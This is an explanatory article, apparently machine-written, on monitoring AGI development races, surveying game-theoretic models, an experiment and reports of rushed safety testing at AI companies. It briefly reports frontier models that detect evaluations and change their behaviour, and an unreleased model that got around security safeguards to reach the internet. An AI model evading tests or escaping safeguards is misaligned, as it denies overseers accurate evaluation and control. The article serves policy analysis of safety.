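# Monitoring progress toward artificial general intelligence to prevent unsafe development races

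## Why anyone would monitor progress toward AGI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most of the intellectual work people can do. Definitions differ, some by a lot, but this one is enough to start with. Several large companies are openly trying to build AGI, and governments, especially those of the United States and China, use industrial and trade policy to help their own developers. "Frontier" refers to both the most capable AI systems at a given time and the companies that build them, which in 2026 include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta.

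Monitoring progress toward AGI means tracking how close the leading developers are to building it. Many people do this out of curiosity or because they have a financial stake, but the proposals discussed here are meant to prevent unsafe development races. Their backers fear that developers who expect to be overtaken will skimp on safety work to finish first. They hope that a shared view of each developer's progress would let companies or governments slow down together before it is too late.

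A race, in this sense, is competition in which developers accept more risk because being first seems valuable enough to justify it. They may cut corners even if being first brings no real advantage.

### What the winner is supposed to get

Companies have a financial reason to race to build AGI. *Avoiding AGI races through self-regulation* (Worley, October 2018) describes a hypothetical race in which two companies each spend $1 trillion to build AGI for a market worth $4 trillion. If one finishes first, it takes the whole market and makes a $3 trillion profit, while the other loses its $1 trillion. If they tie, they split the market and each makes a $1 trillion profit. The expectation of a large payoff is common outside this example too. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a study for the US policy institute RAND, cites estimates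 that AI could be worth up to $17.1–25.6 trillion a year worldwide. It also mentions that Google's co-founder Sergey Brin pushed the company's AI staff toward 60-hour weeks, which he thought necessary to win.

States also stand to gain influence over technical standards, leverage over rivals, and military advantage. Some also fear that a state that fell behind would never catch up. AI systems already do part of the engineering for their successors, so a small lead in AGI might grow into a large one in superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best people in nearly every field. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reports that some writers think the first state to reach superintelligence could take over the world.

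All this could be wrong. Rendall and his co-authors also cite analysts who expect espionage to erase any lead quickly, and the RAND researchers concede that their results would change if latecomers could profit from the winner's efforts. But a company deciding this year how much testing to skip can only act on what it expects.

### Why two careful developers might both hurry

In the RAND model, two countries (or companies) each choose either to be cautious or to speed up by taking resources away from safety. Whoever builds AGI first gets a payoff A, and the other gets a smaller payoff B. If only one speeds up, the cautious one still wins with probability x, which is less than one half. If either speeds up, both lose c, because a disaster from a rushed AGI would harm both.

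With the made-up values A = 12, B = 4, x = 1/4 and c = 1, if both are cautious, each has an even chance of winning and expects 8. If only one hurries, it wins three times out of four and expects 0.75 × 12 + 0.25 × 4 − 1 = 9, while the cautious one expects 5. If both hurry, the odds are even again, but each loses c, so each expects 7.

| | Developer 2 is cautious | Developer 2 speeds up |
|---|---|---|
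| **Developer 1 is cautious** | 8 for each | 5 for Developer 1, 9 for Developer 2 |
| **Developer 1 speeds up** | 9 for Developer 1, 5 for Developer 2 | 7 for each |

Developer 1 gets 9 instead of 8 by speeding up if its rival is cautious, and 7 instead of 5 if its rival speeds up too. It therefore speeds up whatever it expects Developer 2 to do. Developer 2 reasons the same way, so they end up with 7 each when they could have had 8 each. This is a prisoner's dilemma, named after a story in which the police question two suspects separately. Each suspect does better by betraying the other, yet both would be better off if both kept quiet. The outcome in which both developers speed up is also a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither gains by changing its own choice alone, because a developer that went back to caution by itself would drop from 7 to 5.

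Neither developer is reckless, and both would agree to mutual caution if they could count on it. But monitoring alone wouldn't prevent a race, because a developer that could see its rival being careful would still prefer the payoff of 9 from racing to the 8 from mutual caution. Monitoring has to come with a penalty large enough to deter racing. Worley calculated that for his two trillion-dollar companies, this penalty would have to exceed $2 trillion.

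A worse disaster changes the incentives. If c rises from 1 to 3 and nothing else changes, mutual caution is still worth 8 to each developer, but one that speeds up against a cautious rival now gets only 7, so it has no reason to speed up. Mutual hurry is worth 5 to each, and a developer that stays cautious while the other hurries gets 3. There are now two Nash equilibria, one with both cautious and one with both hurrying, and both developers prefer the cautious one. Game theorists call this a coordination game or, in this form, a stag hunt. Each developer lacks assurance about the other, and monitoring can supply it. The game takes this form once c exceeds (0.5 − x)(A − B), the extra gain a developer can expect from jumping ahead of a cautious rival, which is 2 with these numbers.

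Katzke and Futerman (2024) call the contest for superintelligence a "trust dilemma" and think that cooperation is achievable. A 2026 LessWrong post, *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, reaches a similar conclusion with a slightly different calculation. If the other side holds back, building brings a gain of W with probability 1 − p and a catastrophic loss of D with probability p, while holding back brings zero. Holding back is therefore better when p is greater than W / (W + D). That threshold is 10% if catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad.

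That usefully corrects the habit of calling every race a prisoner's dilemma, but the percentages depend on the ratio of D to W, which nobody can measure. One commenter under the post pointed out that a powerful individual might see winning as the difference between dying of old age and living more or less forever, which would make W very large.

Countries also have a reason to track how near AGI is that doesn't depend on what their rivals are doing. In a second version of the RAND model, the two countries choose again every round until AGI arrives, and they earn smaller returns along the way. Suppose the payoffs are the first set of numbers, the prisoner's dilemma, and a country whose rival is cautious earns half a point more per round from caution than from rushing, say because rushed products break. If each country commits to one course until AGI arrives, mutual caution holds as long as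 the chance of AGI arriving in any given round stays below one in three. Above that, the final prize outweighs the steady returns, and mutual caution no longer holds. Restraint would then be hardest to maintain when it mattered most, which is a reason to reach agreement early and to know how near AGI is, so that countries can tell how long they have to do so.

### Sign, observer, threshold, response

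Any plan to calm a race by monitoring it needs four things: an indicator that people take as a sign of progress toward AGI, someone able to observe it, a threshold at which an agreed response is due, and a response that the parties are able and willing to carry out. In a simplified example, an auditor with access to every frontier company gives each new model the same test of research ability, and when any model scores above 80%, all the companies stop training larger models for three months. If one of the four requirements fails, the other three are of little use, and problems with each are not hard to find.

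Rendall and his co-authors report that frontier systems can often detect when someone is testing them and sometimes adapt their behaviour. A score may therefore show little beyond how a model behaves during a test. They also remark that AI "escapes easy counting, unlike planes or missiles".

Even a good indicator of AI progress is useful only if someone has access to developers' internal work. According to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026), OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September 2026 after an unreleased internal model got around security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet. Anyone tracking only released products could not have observed that model.

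Even companies that want a threshold for slowing down have had trouble agreeing on one. Anthropic and OpenAI have observers on both sides and now share data on how fast their models are improving, but they disagree on how to measure the improvement and on when to slow down, as Euronews' *Can OpenAI and Anthropic agree on when to slow down AI?* (2026) reported on 8 December.

The weakest link may be the response. One possible response is pacing, which means slowing the growth of AI capability so that safety work and institutions can keep up. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), signed by 1,171 employees of frontier companies, states that the world has neither the technical nor the governance tools to do this across the whole frontier.

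### How the idea developed

Researchers worried about AGI races well before anyone had a system that could start one. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman wrote a mathematical model of such a race in 2013, and much of the later work builds on it. Worley's 2018 paper proposed a self-regulatory body for AGI developers, like those that doctors and lawyers have. The body would use inspections, among other tools, so that companies could check that the others were keeping their word. Without inspections, Worley expected companies to pretend to cooperate while racing in secret.

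In the same year the Foresight Institute, a US non-profit, held a strategy meeting on coordination among the great powers, with participants from OpenAI, DeepMind and Google Brain. The resulting white paper, *Artificial General Intelligence*, by Duettmann, Afanasjeva and colleagues, recommended starting with cooperation on low-stakes matters, so that habits and institutions would exist when the stakes rose. It also called for "benchmarks commonly accepted among actors", benchmarks being standard ways to score and compare AI systems, and suggested studying the history of nuclear weapons for possible lessons on flagging dangerous trends and stepping in during a crisis. The paper outlines most of the chain but doesn't give any value at which someone would have to stop.

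The idea reached the general public on 22 March 2023 with the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). The signatories, who eventually numbered 31,810, called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be "public and verifiable" and to include all key actors, and they wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not act quickly. Developers and independent experts would use the pause to write shared safety protocols, which outside auditors would check. The signatories stressed that they were not calling for a halt to AI development in general. They also asked for lasting oversight and tracking of highly capable systems and of large pools of computing power. They quoted OpenAI's own statement that at some point the most advanced efforts might need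 to agree to limit how fast they increased the computing power behind new models, and said that this point had come.

Of the four links, the letter had a response (a six-month pause, which the labs did not carry out) and a rough threshold (GPT-4), but no indicator. The signatories did not specify how to tell whether a system still in training was more powerful than GPT-4, or who would check.

By 2026 the demand was coming from inside the companies. The signatories of the employees' statement, published in July, included OpenAI's chief scientist and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. In September Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that investing in safety was no longer enough and that capabilities had to advance more slowly, though progress would "still seem fast". At the end of November he announced that Anthropic had postponed training its next model until at least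 January. Lotz notes that Anthropic and OpenAI have acknowledged that slowing down puts them at a disadvantage against competitors. A company that pauses alone is in the position of the cautious developer in the table, whose payoff is 5.

### Is the race the thing to fear?

Rendall and his co-authors think an AI race would be dangerous, though not everyone agrees. They identify three dangers for a country that races: a rival may win anyway, the race may start a war, and the winner may lose control of what it has built. They also doubt that China is racing toward superintelligence, and they worry that American talk of a race could provoke one.

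Others think that coming second would be worse. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that the United States should compete hard for the sake of safety. A country that is well ahead can give up part of its lead to spend time making its systems safe, whereas a country that is level with its rival can't do that without falling behind. This is a serious argument, and it starts from the same worry about safety. Rendall and his co-authors think its weak point is the assumption that China would not react as it lost, and that Washington would really use its lead to work on safety.

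Others object to the controls. Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the US House, said in September 2026 that a moratorium would make the country lose its edge over China and that AI companies can regulate themselves (Reuters, cited in Qi, 2026, *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*). Delay would also mean deaths that AI could have prevented, if it advances medicine as much as its builders expect. Amodei, who wants to slow down, acknowledges this; his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. The Chinese experts quoted in Qi's article, which ran in the Chinese state-run *Global Times*, have a different complaint. They think Americans on both sides of the slowdown debate share the aim of holding China back. Any monitoring scheme that needs China's consent will have to overcome that suspicion.

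Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, advise the United States neither to try to win the race nor to restrict its pace, but to focus on surviving whatever course AI takes. When RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House commissioned papers on the AGI race, they asked experts, among other questions, whether the greatest source of risk was the race itself or the murky period before AGI (Perry World House, *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, 2025). Monitoring would directly address the uncertainty of that period, whatever its effect on the race.

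Some people in this debate would change their position if they had monitoring they could trust. *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (Betz, 2026) reports that Amodei supports a full pause in frontier development, provided that it is global, includes China, and can be verified.

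## How a race lowers safety

In the RAND model, a developer is either cautious or in a hurry. Real developers choose how much care to take, often without knowing how capable their rivals are. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models both the choice and the uncertainty. It calculates how much safety each team in a race would give up, and concludes that teams give up more when they know how capable they and their rivals are. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to calm a race by showing each team's progress to the others.

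### The 2013 model

In the model, n teams are trying to build the first true AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely. Each team also chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, so a weaker team can beat a stronger one by being less careful. The winner's project then succeeds with probability s and otherwise ends in disaster, regardless of the losers' precautions.

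A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who builds the AI. At e = 1 it takes the extreme view that a rival's safe and successful AI would be as bad as a disaster.

The number µ sets how much capability matters compared with risk-taking. Dropping every precaution gains a team one point at most. If capabilities run from 0 to 10, one point will rarely change the winner. If they run from 0 to 0.5, one point is enough to beat any fully careful rival.

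Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium in three situations: nobody knows any team's capability, each team knows only its own, or everyone knows everyone's.

**No information.** In this case, teams don't know their own capability. The three researchers thought this was close to the AI research of their day, when a team knew its staff and budget but not how hard AI would be to build. Since nothing distinguishes these teams, they all choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n.

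If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e to the team, so its expected gain is εse/µ. Its expected loss is ε/n, because the added danger only matters if the team wins. The gain and loss are equal at s = µ/(en), where the risk of disaster is 1 − µ/(en). If µ is at least en, no team gains by lowering its safety, so every team is totally safe.

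Two teams with e = 1 and µ = 2 are just inside the safe region. If one lowered its safety from 1 to 0.9, its chance of winning would rise from 50% to about 55%. But a tenth of its wins would end in disaster, so its chance of winning without a disaster would fall to about 49%.

**Private information.** A team that knows only its own capability, c, chooses a safety level of s = c/(en − e + 1), capped at 1. With two teams and e = 1, each team's safety level is half its capability. A team with a capability of 2 therefore takes every precaution, while one with a capability of 0.5 chooses a safety level of 0.25. The weak team takes more risk because it would rarely win otherwise, and it has little to lose by making an unlikely win more dangerous.

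The more capable team still wins, so the risk of disaster depends on the winner's capability. With µ = 2, the more capable of two teams has an average capability of 4/3 and therefore an average safety of 2/3, so the risk is 1/3. In general, the risk is 1 − µn/((n + 1)(en − e + 1)) when µ is below en − e + 1, and (en − e + 1)ⁿ/((n + 1)µⁿ) otherwise.

**Public information.** When every team knows everything, only the gap Δ between the best team and the runner-up matters. To overtake a leader with safety s, the runner-up has to cut its safety to just below s − Δ. Winning that way is worth about s − Δ to the runner-up, and letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The leader picks the highest safety at which the runner-up would still rather let it win, which is s = Δ/e, or 1 if the gap is larger than e. The leader can therefore be completely safe when it is far ahead, but takes very few precautions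 when a rival is just behind.

Averaged over all possible gaps, the risk is 1 − µ/(e(n + 1)) when µ is below e. When µ is e or more, the average risk is that expression plus (µ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/(e(n + 1)µⁿ). For two teams with e = 1 and µ = 2, the average risk is 5/12.

These formulas give the following risks of disaster:

| Teams, enmity, range of capability | No information | Private information | Public information |
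|---|---|---|---|
| n = 2, e = 1, µ = 2 | 0 | 1/3 (33%) | 5/12 (42%) |
| n = 2, e = 0.5, µ = 2 | 0 | 3/16 (19%) | 11/48 (23%) |
| n = 2, e = 1, µ = 1 | 1/2 (50%) | 2/3 (67%) | 2/3 (67%) |
| n = 2, e = 0.5, µ = 1 | 0 | 5/9 (56%) | 5/12 (42%) |
| n = 5, e = 1, µ = 2 | 3/5 (60%) | 2/3 (67%) | about 67% |

A higher µ or lower enmity (e) reduces the risk in all three situations. Adding teams usually increases it. With no information, e = 1 and µ = 2, going from two teams to five raises the risk from zero to 60%. Adding teams can lower the risk when information is private and µ is high. At e = 0.5 and µ = 5, the risk is 3% with two teams and 1.3% with five, because only weak teams take risks in that case and the strongest of five teams is rarely weak.

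Armstrong and colleagues thought people could do little about µ, because it depends mostly on the technology. They were more hopeful that trust-building, shared discoveries and joint projects could reduce enmity, and they wanted groups to merge.

In the fourth row, unlike the others, public information is safer than private. Suppose the leader has a capability of 0.6 and a rival has 0.1. If the leader knows only its own score, it chooses a safety of 0.4, because the rival could be right behind. If it can also see the rival's score, it chooses total safety. When µ is high, private information is safer, because a dangerous winner then requires every team to be weak, while under public information it requires only a close second. In the model, complete ignorance is safest, but no company is completely ignorant of its own models' capabilities. The model therefore doesn't support a simple rule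 that secrecy is safer than openness.

### Why ignorance comes out safest

A team that knows nothing sets its safety for an average race. Once it knows more, it can adjust its safety to the race it is in, but the extra care it takes in easy races doesn't make up for the extra risk it takes in hard ones. This is partly because safety can't go above 1. In the first row of the table, teams that know nothing already take every precaution, so knowing more can only lower their safety.

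But this result also depends on the teams being able to do very little with what they know. The race happens once, and nobody can make a promise, check one or punish a broken one, so a team that learns about a rival can only use the information to decide how many precautions to drop. The information also covers only capability. No team sees another's safety level before choosing its own, though an inspector would most want to check safety.

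The teams don't learn anything about danger either. They know from the start that a safety level of 0.7 means a 30% chance of disaster, so an accident at a rival couldn't convince them that AI is more dangerous than they thought. In reality, discovering this might be one of the main benefits of monitoring.

Armstrong and colleagues wrote that better-coordinated teams might agree to move away from the equilibrium, and that secrecy could undermine the trust needed for such a deal. Later models of disclosure drop several of the 2013 model's assumptions. The 2013 result is a good reason not to publish a capability ranking on its own, but it is a much weaker argument against monitoring that comes with an agreement.

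### When delay is itself a precaution

The 2013 model doesn't include time, so a team can't make its AI safer by taking longer. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, November 2026) models the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human experts in every field. Developers divide their computing power between customers, capability research and safety research. In this model, safety depends mostly on time, because safety research builds up knowledge that protects all later systems. With Gan's numbers, one year of safety research cuts the danger at each later stage to about 36% of what it would have been. Slower development leaves more time to learn before the most dangerous systems arrive, but it also means longer exposure to existing systems.

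Three racing developers get through this period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If all three followed the same rule on research spending, the one best for the group, they would take 69 months, with about a 4% chance of catastrophe.

Gan separates two causes of developers' hurry. The first is the contest, in which developers who arrive earlier have a better chance of winning the commercial prize. The second is that each developer counts only its own loss from a catastrophe that would hit them all. Removing the contest first closes more than 90% of the gap in catastrophe risk between racing and the common rule. That share depends on the order of removal, because ignoring others' losses gives more weight to every private reason to hurry. Averaged over both orders, the contest accounts for 65% of the gap, or 44% if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%.

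Nobody measured these inputs. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan set the strength of the contest so that racing developers would put half their computing power into capability research. Impatience and disregard for others' losses could explain only a small part of that speed, so the contest had to explain the rest, which makes the importance of the prize partly an assumption. If the period lasts less than about 13 months, or the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12%, no strength of contest reproduces the assumed speed.

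A developer has more reason to slow down if it learns from monitoring how dangerous its work is, but it would still fall behind its rivals by slowing down alone.

### Safe and unsafe moves over many rounds

Developers in a real race can also react to one another during it. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race with many rounds, and in each round a developer plays either SAFE or UNSAFE. SAFE costs money and moves the developer forward at speed 1. UNSAFE is free and moves it at a higher speed, v. Developers split some income in every round, with more going to the faster one, and whoever finishes first wins a large prize.

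A developer that always plays UNSAFE has a probability p of a setback that wipes out its gains. Playing UNSAFE half the time halves that risk. In any round, others may also find out that its work is unsafe and refuse to use the product, so it earns nothing for that round.

The researchers simulated a population of 100 developers who copy whoever is doing well. Some always play SAFE, some always play UNSAFE, and others start with SAFE and then repeat their rival's last move.

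The results depend mainly on how long the race is. In a short race, the final prize matters far more than the income along the way. Two developers who are both safe or both unsafe finish together and split the prize, but the unsafe pair finishes v times as fast and keeps its winnings with probability 1 − p. Both developers therefore do better per round by being safe if (1 − p)v < 1, or equivalently if p > 1 − 1/v.

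That doesn't mean they will be safe, because an unsafe developer that meets a safe one takes the whole prize. When developers copy success, safety wins out only if p is greater than 1 − 1/(3v). For v = 1.5, the two thresholds are 0.33 and 0.78:

| Probability of a setback (short race, v = 1.5) | Better for developers as a group | What developers end up doing | Effect of enforcing safety |
|---|---|---|---|
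| Below 0.33 | UNSAFE | UNSAFE | Harmful, because it slows useful work |
| 0.33 to 0.78 | SAFE | UNSAFE | Helpful |
| Above 0.78 | SAFE | SAFE | None |

Han and colleagues call the middle row the dilemma zone. For short races, they recommend regulation only in this zone. The zone grows as more developers join, because a larger group is likely to include at least one unsafe developer, and that developer wins. With enough developers, there is no level of risk at which they all choose safety without regulation.

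In a long race, by contrast, the prize is so far off that developers care more about the income from each round, and being caught neglecting safety hurts them. They mostly play SAFE, and when the risk is low they may be more careful than is best for the group. The recommendation in that case is to encourage risk-taking, sometimes by monitoring less.

Policymakers should be careful with these thresholds because "better for the group" means better for the developers on average. In the first row, a 30% chance of disaster counts as acceptable because the developers that took the risk are the ones that lose their earnings. Han and colleagues also tried spreading the damage among all the racers, which did not move the boundaries in short races, but they still did not count harm to people outside the race. If a disaster could reach the public, the case for enforcing safety would probably begin far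 below 0.33.

A regulator would also have to know the value of p, which nobody knows, and whether the race was short or long. Monitoring progress toward AGI could at least help the regulator judge the length of the race.

In a follow-up paper, *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues dropped the assumption that every developer competes equally with every other. The results barely changed when they placed developers on a grid where each one raced only its neighbours. Developers behaved unsafely much less often when a few had many rivals and most had only a few. They suggest that regulators could focus on those few well-connected developers and influence the rest through them. But their simulated populations had between 100 and 1,024 developers, and only a handful of companies are at the frontier of AI, so it is hard to know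 how much of this applies to them.

### What people did in an experimental race

The simulated developers follow rules written for them. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had real people play a similar game. They analysed the choices of 338 participants, who played online in pairs as rival technology companies. In every round a participant chose Safe, which moved their company one step, or Unsafe, which moved it 1.5 steps and also paid more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units of game money, worth £2.

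Playing Unsafe raised a participant's risk of a setback. Depending on the group, the risk for someone who never played Safe was 10%, 60% or 90%. Only participants who won or tied could have a setback, and those who did lost everything they had earned in the race.

Before collecting data, the researchers registered two main predictions: people facing a maximum risk of 90% would play Safe more often than those facing 60%, and a participant's taste for risk, measured beforehand with a choice of gambles, would predict Unsafe play. Neither prediction held. Participants chose Unsafe 56% of the time at both maximums. A 10% group, which the researchers added later, chose Unsafe 64% of the time.

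The payoffs help explain why more than half of all moves were Unsafe at a 90% maximum risk. Two players who always play Safe can expect 59 units each, while two who always play Unsafe at that risk can expect only 6.8 each. But a player who always plays Safe against a rival who always plays Unsafe can expect just 5.4. So if neither player ever changes course, playing Unsafe against an Unsafe rival is still slightly better than playing Safe. This is another stag hunt, in which each player has good reason to watch what the other does.

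Participants do seem to have watched their rivals. After the two predictions failed, the researchers looked for other patterns, and the clearest was that people played Unsafe more often when their rival had just done so. In the fullest version of the analysis, the coefficient is 0.607, which means that for a participant who had last played Safe and was roughly level with the rival, the odds of an Unsafe move were about 1.8 times as high after the rival played Unsafe. The evidence is weaker in the type of statistical model that the researchers had registered in advance, where the coefficient is only 0.28 and the p-value is 0.057, just short of the usual standard for significance.

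The evidence for the claim in the paper's title, that falling behind drives unsafe development, is weaker still. Participants who were ahead played Unsafe less when both participants had last played Safe, but the association is barely significant (p = 0.048) when the analysis accounts for each person's first move, and not significant (p = 0.113) when it doesn't. In a simpler analysis without interactions between the variables, people who were ahead played Unsafe slightly more, if anything. Fernández Domingos and Han warn against reading these associations as cause and effect.

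A reckless winner in this experiment also risked only their own money, whereas the fear about AGI is that one developer's disaster would harm everyone. The experiment can't show whether shared danger would make people more careful, out of concern for others, or less careful, because they would bear only part of the harm.

The most interesting detail for monitoring may be that participants saw their rival's last move, progress and accumulated risk after every round. They had nearly perfect monitoring but no way to make an agreement, and they still chose Unsafe more often than not. No group played without this information, so it is unclear whether having it made participants choose Unsafe more or less often.

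### Shortened testing at AI companies

In the real world, an Unsafe move might be a company cutting its safety tests short to launch before a rival. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes how a company that delays a release for more testing risks losing customers to less cautious competitors. Several reports describe companies rushing or skipping checks, but it is harder to show that competition was the reason.

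The best-documented case is GPT-4o, which OpenAI launched in May 2024. According to a Washington Post investigation, staff had one week to test whether the model could help cause a catastrophe. Three people familiar with the matter described pressure to meet a launch date that company leaders had already set. One of them said the launch party invitations went out before anyone knew whether the model was safe.

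An OpenAI representative admitted that the timing was "squeezed" but said that a week was enough to complete the tests. The company had also planned to launch an earlier, already tested version if anything alarming turned up. The rush is therefore well established, but nobody in the article blames a rival for it.

Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026. According to Fox Business' *5 most explosive claims from Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sam Altman*, the state alleges that OpenAI moved a launch forward to the day before a Google release, and that its chief executive, Sam Altman, personally overruled safety staff who wanted more time. The allegations are unproven, but if true, they would describe a near-textbook example of a race lowering safety.

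The testimony about motive is more direct for o3, which OpenAI was preparing in April 2025. Testers had six months for GPT-4 but only days for o3, according to a Financial Times report that The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* summarises. The newspaper's sources said that OpenAI wanted to release faster to keep up with Meta, Google and xAI. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* quotes one tester who called the shorter schedule "reckless".

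METR, an outside group that evaluates models for OpenAI, said that it tested o3 "in a relatively short time" and with simple tools, and that more effort would probably have produced higher scores (TechCrunch, *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*). A named source has therefore confirmed the hurry, but the reason for it still comes only from anonymous sources, and two models are weak evidence of a trend. Testers may also have become faster between GPT-4 and o3, though some of those involved said the work was less thorough.

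The evidence in other cases is weaker. Fortune (2026) reported in February that a watchdog group had accused OpenAI of breaking its own safety commitments, and possibly California's new AI safety law, when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI says it complied with the law. The company was trying to win back its lead in AI coding at the time, which fits the theory that a race lowers safety, but the timing alone doesn't prove a motive.

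Microsoft released a version of GPT-4 in India before OpenAI's safety board had reviewed it, according to court testimony reported in TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*. The witness said that the model posed no huge risk but that the precedent worried her. The early release may have been the result of a race, or the two companies may simply have failed to coordinate.

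Nearly all of these cases are about OpenAI. That could mean OpenAI cuts more corners than its competitors, or only that more of its former staff talk to reporters and more people sue it. To show that competition was the cause, someone would need to compare how long a company tests similar models when a rival is about to launch and when none is, or find internal documents that explain why the company chose a launch date. Lawsuits may eventually make such documents public.

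OpenAI is also the clearest example of a company slowing down while its rivals were close, because it delayed training after an unreleased model escaped. Lotz dates the delay to September 2026, but *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) had already reported a pause in August and a shift of resources to safety. OpenAI's announcement, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, also cites early evidence that its upcoming Astra model might reach the "Critical" level for cyberattack ability in its safety rules. Both reasons were things OpenAI had learned about the danger of its own models, and the teams in the 2013 model cannot learn such things.

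## When knowing a rival's progress helps and when it harms

Monitoring would mostly tell companies about each other's AI systems, which may not make anyone more careful. In the 2013 model, such knowledge usually led teams to take more risk. If that were true of races in general, monitoring them would be a mistake.

Results from later models are more mixed. The effect of information depends on how much luck affects the race, whether developers can respond to what they learn, how fast the information spreads, and whether it concerns a rival's capability or a danger.

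### How much luck decides the winner

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, kept most of the 2013 model but added luck. A state's performance, k, is still its capability minus its safety level, but state 1 now beats state 2 only with probability

e^(mk₁) / (e^(mk₁) + e^(mk₂)).

The number m measures how decisive the race is. At m = 0, all competitors are equally likely to win, regardless of performance. As m grows, the better performer wins more reliably. The 2013 model is the extreme case, in which the better performer always wins.

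Suppose two equally capable states both take every precaution, and each thinks the other's victory would be as bad as a disaster. Each has a 50% chance of winning without a disaster. If one of them cuts its safety from 1 to 0.9 when m = 1, its chance of winning rises only to 52.5%, and its chance of winning without a disaster falls to 47%. In a more decisive race, with m = 10, the same cut raises its chance of winning to 73% and its chance of winning without a disaster to 66%, so it has a reason to cut safety.

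As in 2013, states that know nothing are always at least as safe as states that know only their own capability. But whether public information is safer than private information now depends on m. With capabilities ranging from 0 to µ = 1.44 and an enmity of 0.9, public information is safer when m is below 6 and more dangerous above 6.

This happens because the temptation to cut corners in a close race, which is the main danger under public information, disappears quickly as luck matters more. The main danger under private information is that weak states gamble. They also become more careful as luck matters more, but much more slowly.

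The harm from openness may also be small. In the extreme case where luck plays no part, the 2013 formulas give a risk of about 49% for these values, whether information is private or public.

Emery-Xu and colleagues expect m to be low in a new field and high in a mature one or near the end of a race. Their example is the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the United States could forecast how long the work would take, and it was putting speed ahead of safety. If AI follows the same pattern, publishing everyone's capabilities would help early in the race but do harm late.

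In 2023 the three researchers warned against hype about language models because experts thought transformative AI was still decades away. That reassurance is now much less convincing. Developers who expect AGI within a few years probably also think the race is decisive. But nobody has measured m for AI, so nobody knows whether it has passed the point where openness becomes harmful.

The historical evidence is thin. Emery-Xu and colleagues offer one case for each combination of public or private information and a large or small gap. The missile race of the 1950s is their case for private information and a large gap. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted of missiles his country didn't have, the US Air Force believed it was far behind, and the United States built quickly. In 1961 the Americans had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviets had four. This case illustrates well how a false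 belief can speed up a race, and verified information might have prevented it. But the two countries were racing to build more missiles, while the model is about how carefully states develop a new technology.

Even a large, well-known gap between rivals doesn't always reduce risk. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) find that when rivals are only moderately hostile, or the one behind is not very capable, the one behind doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite related work by Stafford in which a larger gap lowers the risk between mild rivals but raises it between bitter ones.

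Like the 2013 model, the model by Emery-Xu and colleagues leaves out agreements, but they point out that information would play a different role if states could make agreements and react to each other's behaviour.

### Two firms and a moving safety threshold

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (2026), the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh model two firms that can react to each other at any time. Each firm chooses a speed from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). A safety threshold represents the level of capability that people know how to handle. It rises at a fixed rate g, between 0 and 1, that the firms can't change.

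Let D be the distance by which the more capable firm is above the threshold. The hazard, meaning the rate at which disaster strikes, is

λ(D) = 0 when D ≤ 0, and λ(D) = λ₀ + φ(D) when D > 0.

Here λ₀ is a possible jump in danger when the frontier crosses the threshold. The function φ starts at zero and never falls as D grows. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. Until then, a firm with capability A₁ and a rival at A₂ earns e^(αA₁ − βA₂). The firm's profit rises with its own progress at rate α and falls with its rival's progress at the smaller rate β, so both firms gain when they advance together.

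Fudenberg and Koh compare a racing strategy, in which a firm always goes at full speed, with a pacing strategy, which depends on where the firms are. Under the pacing strategy, two tied firms race while they are below the threshold, move along it at speed g once they reach it, and pause if they are above it. A firm that is behind races to catch up, and the leader chooses its best response, which may be to pause until the other firm arrives.

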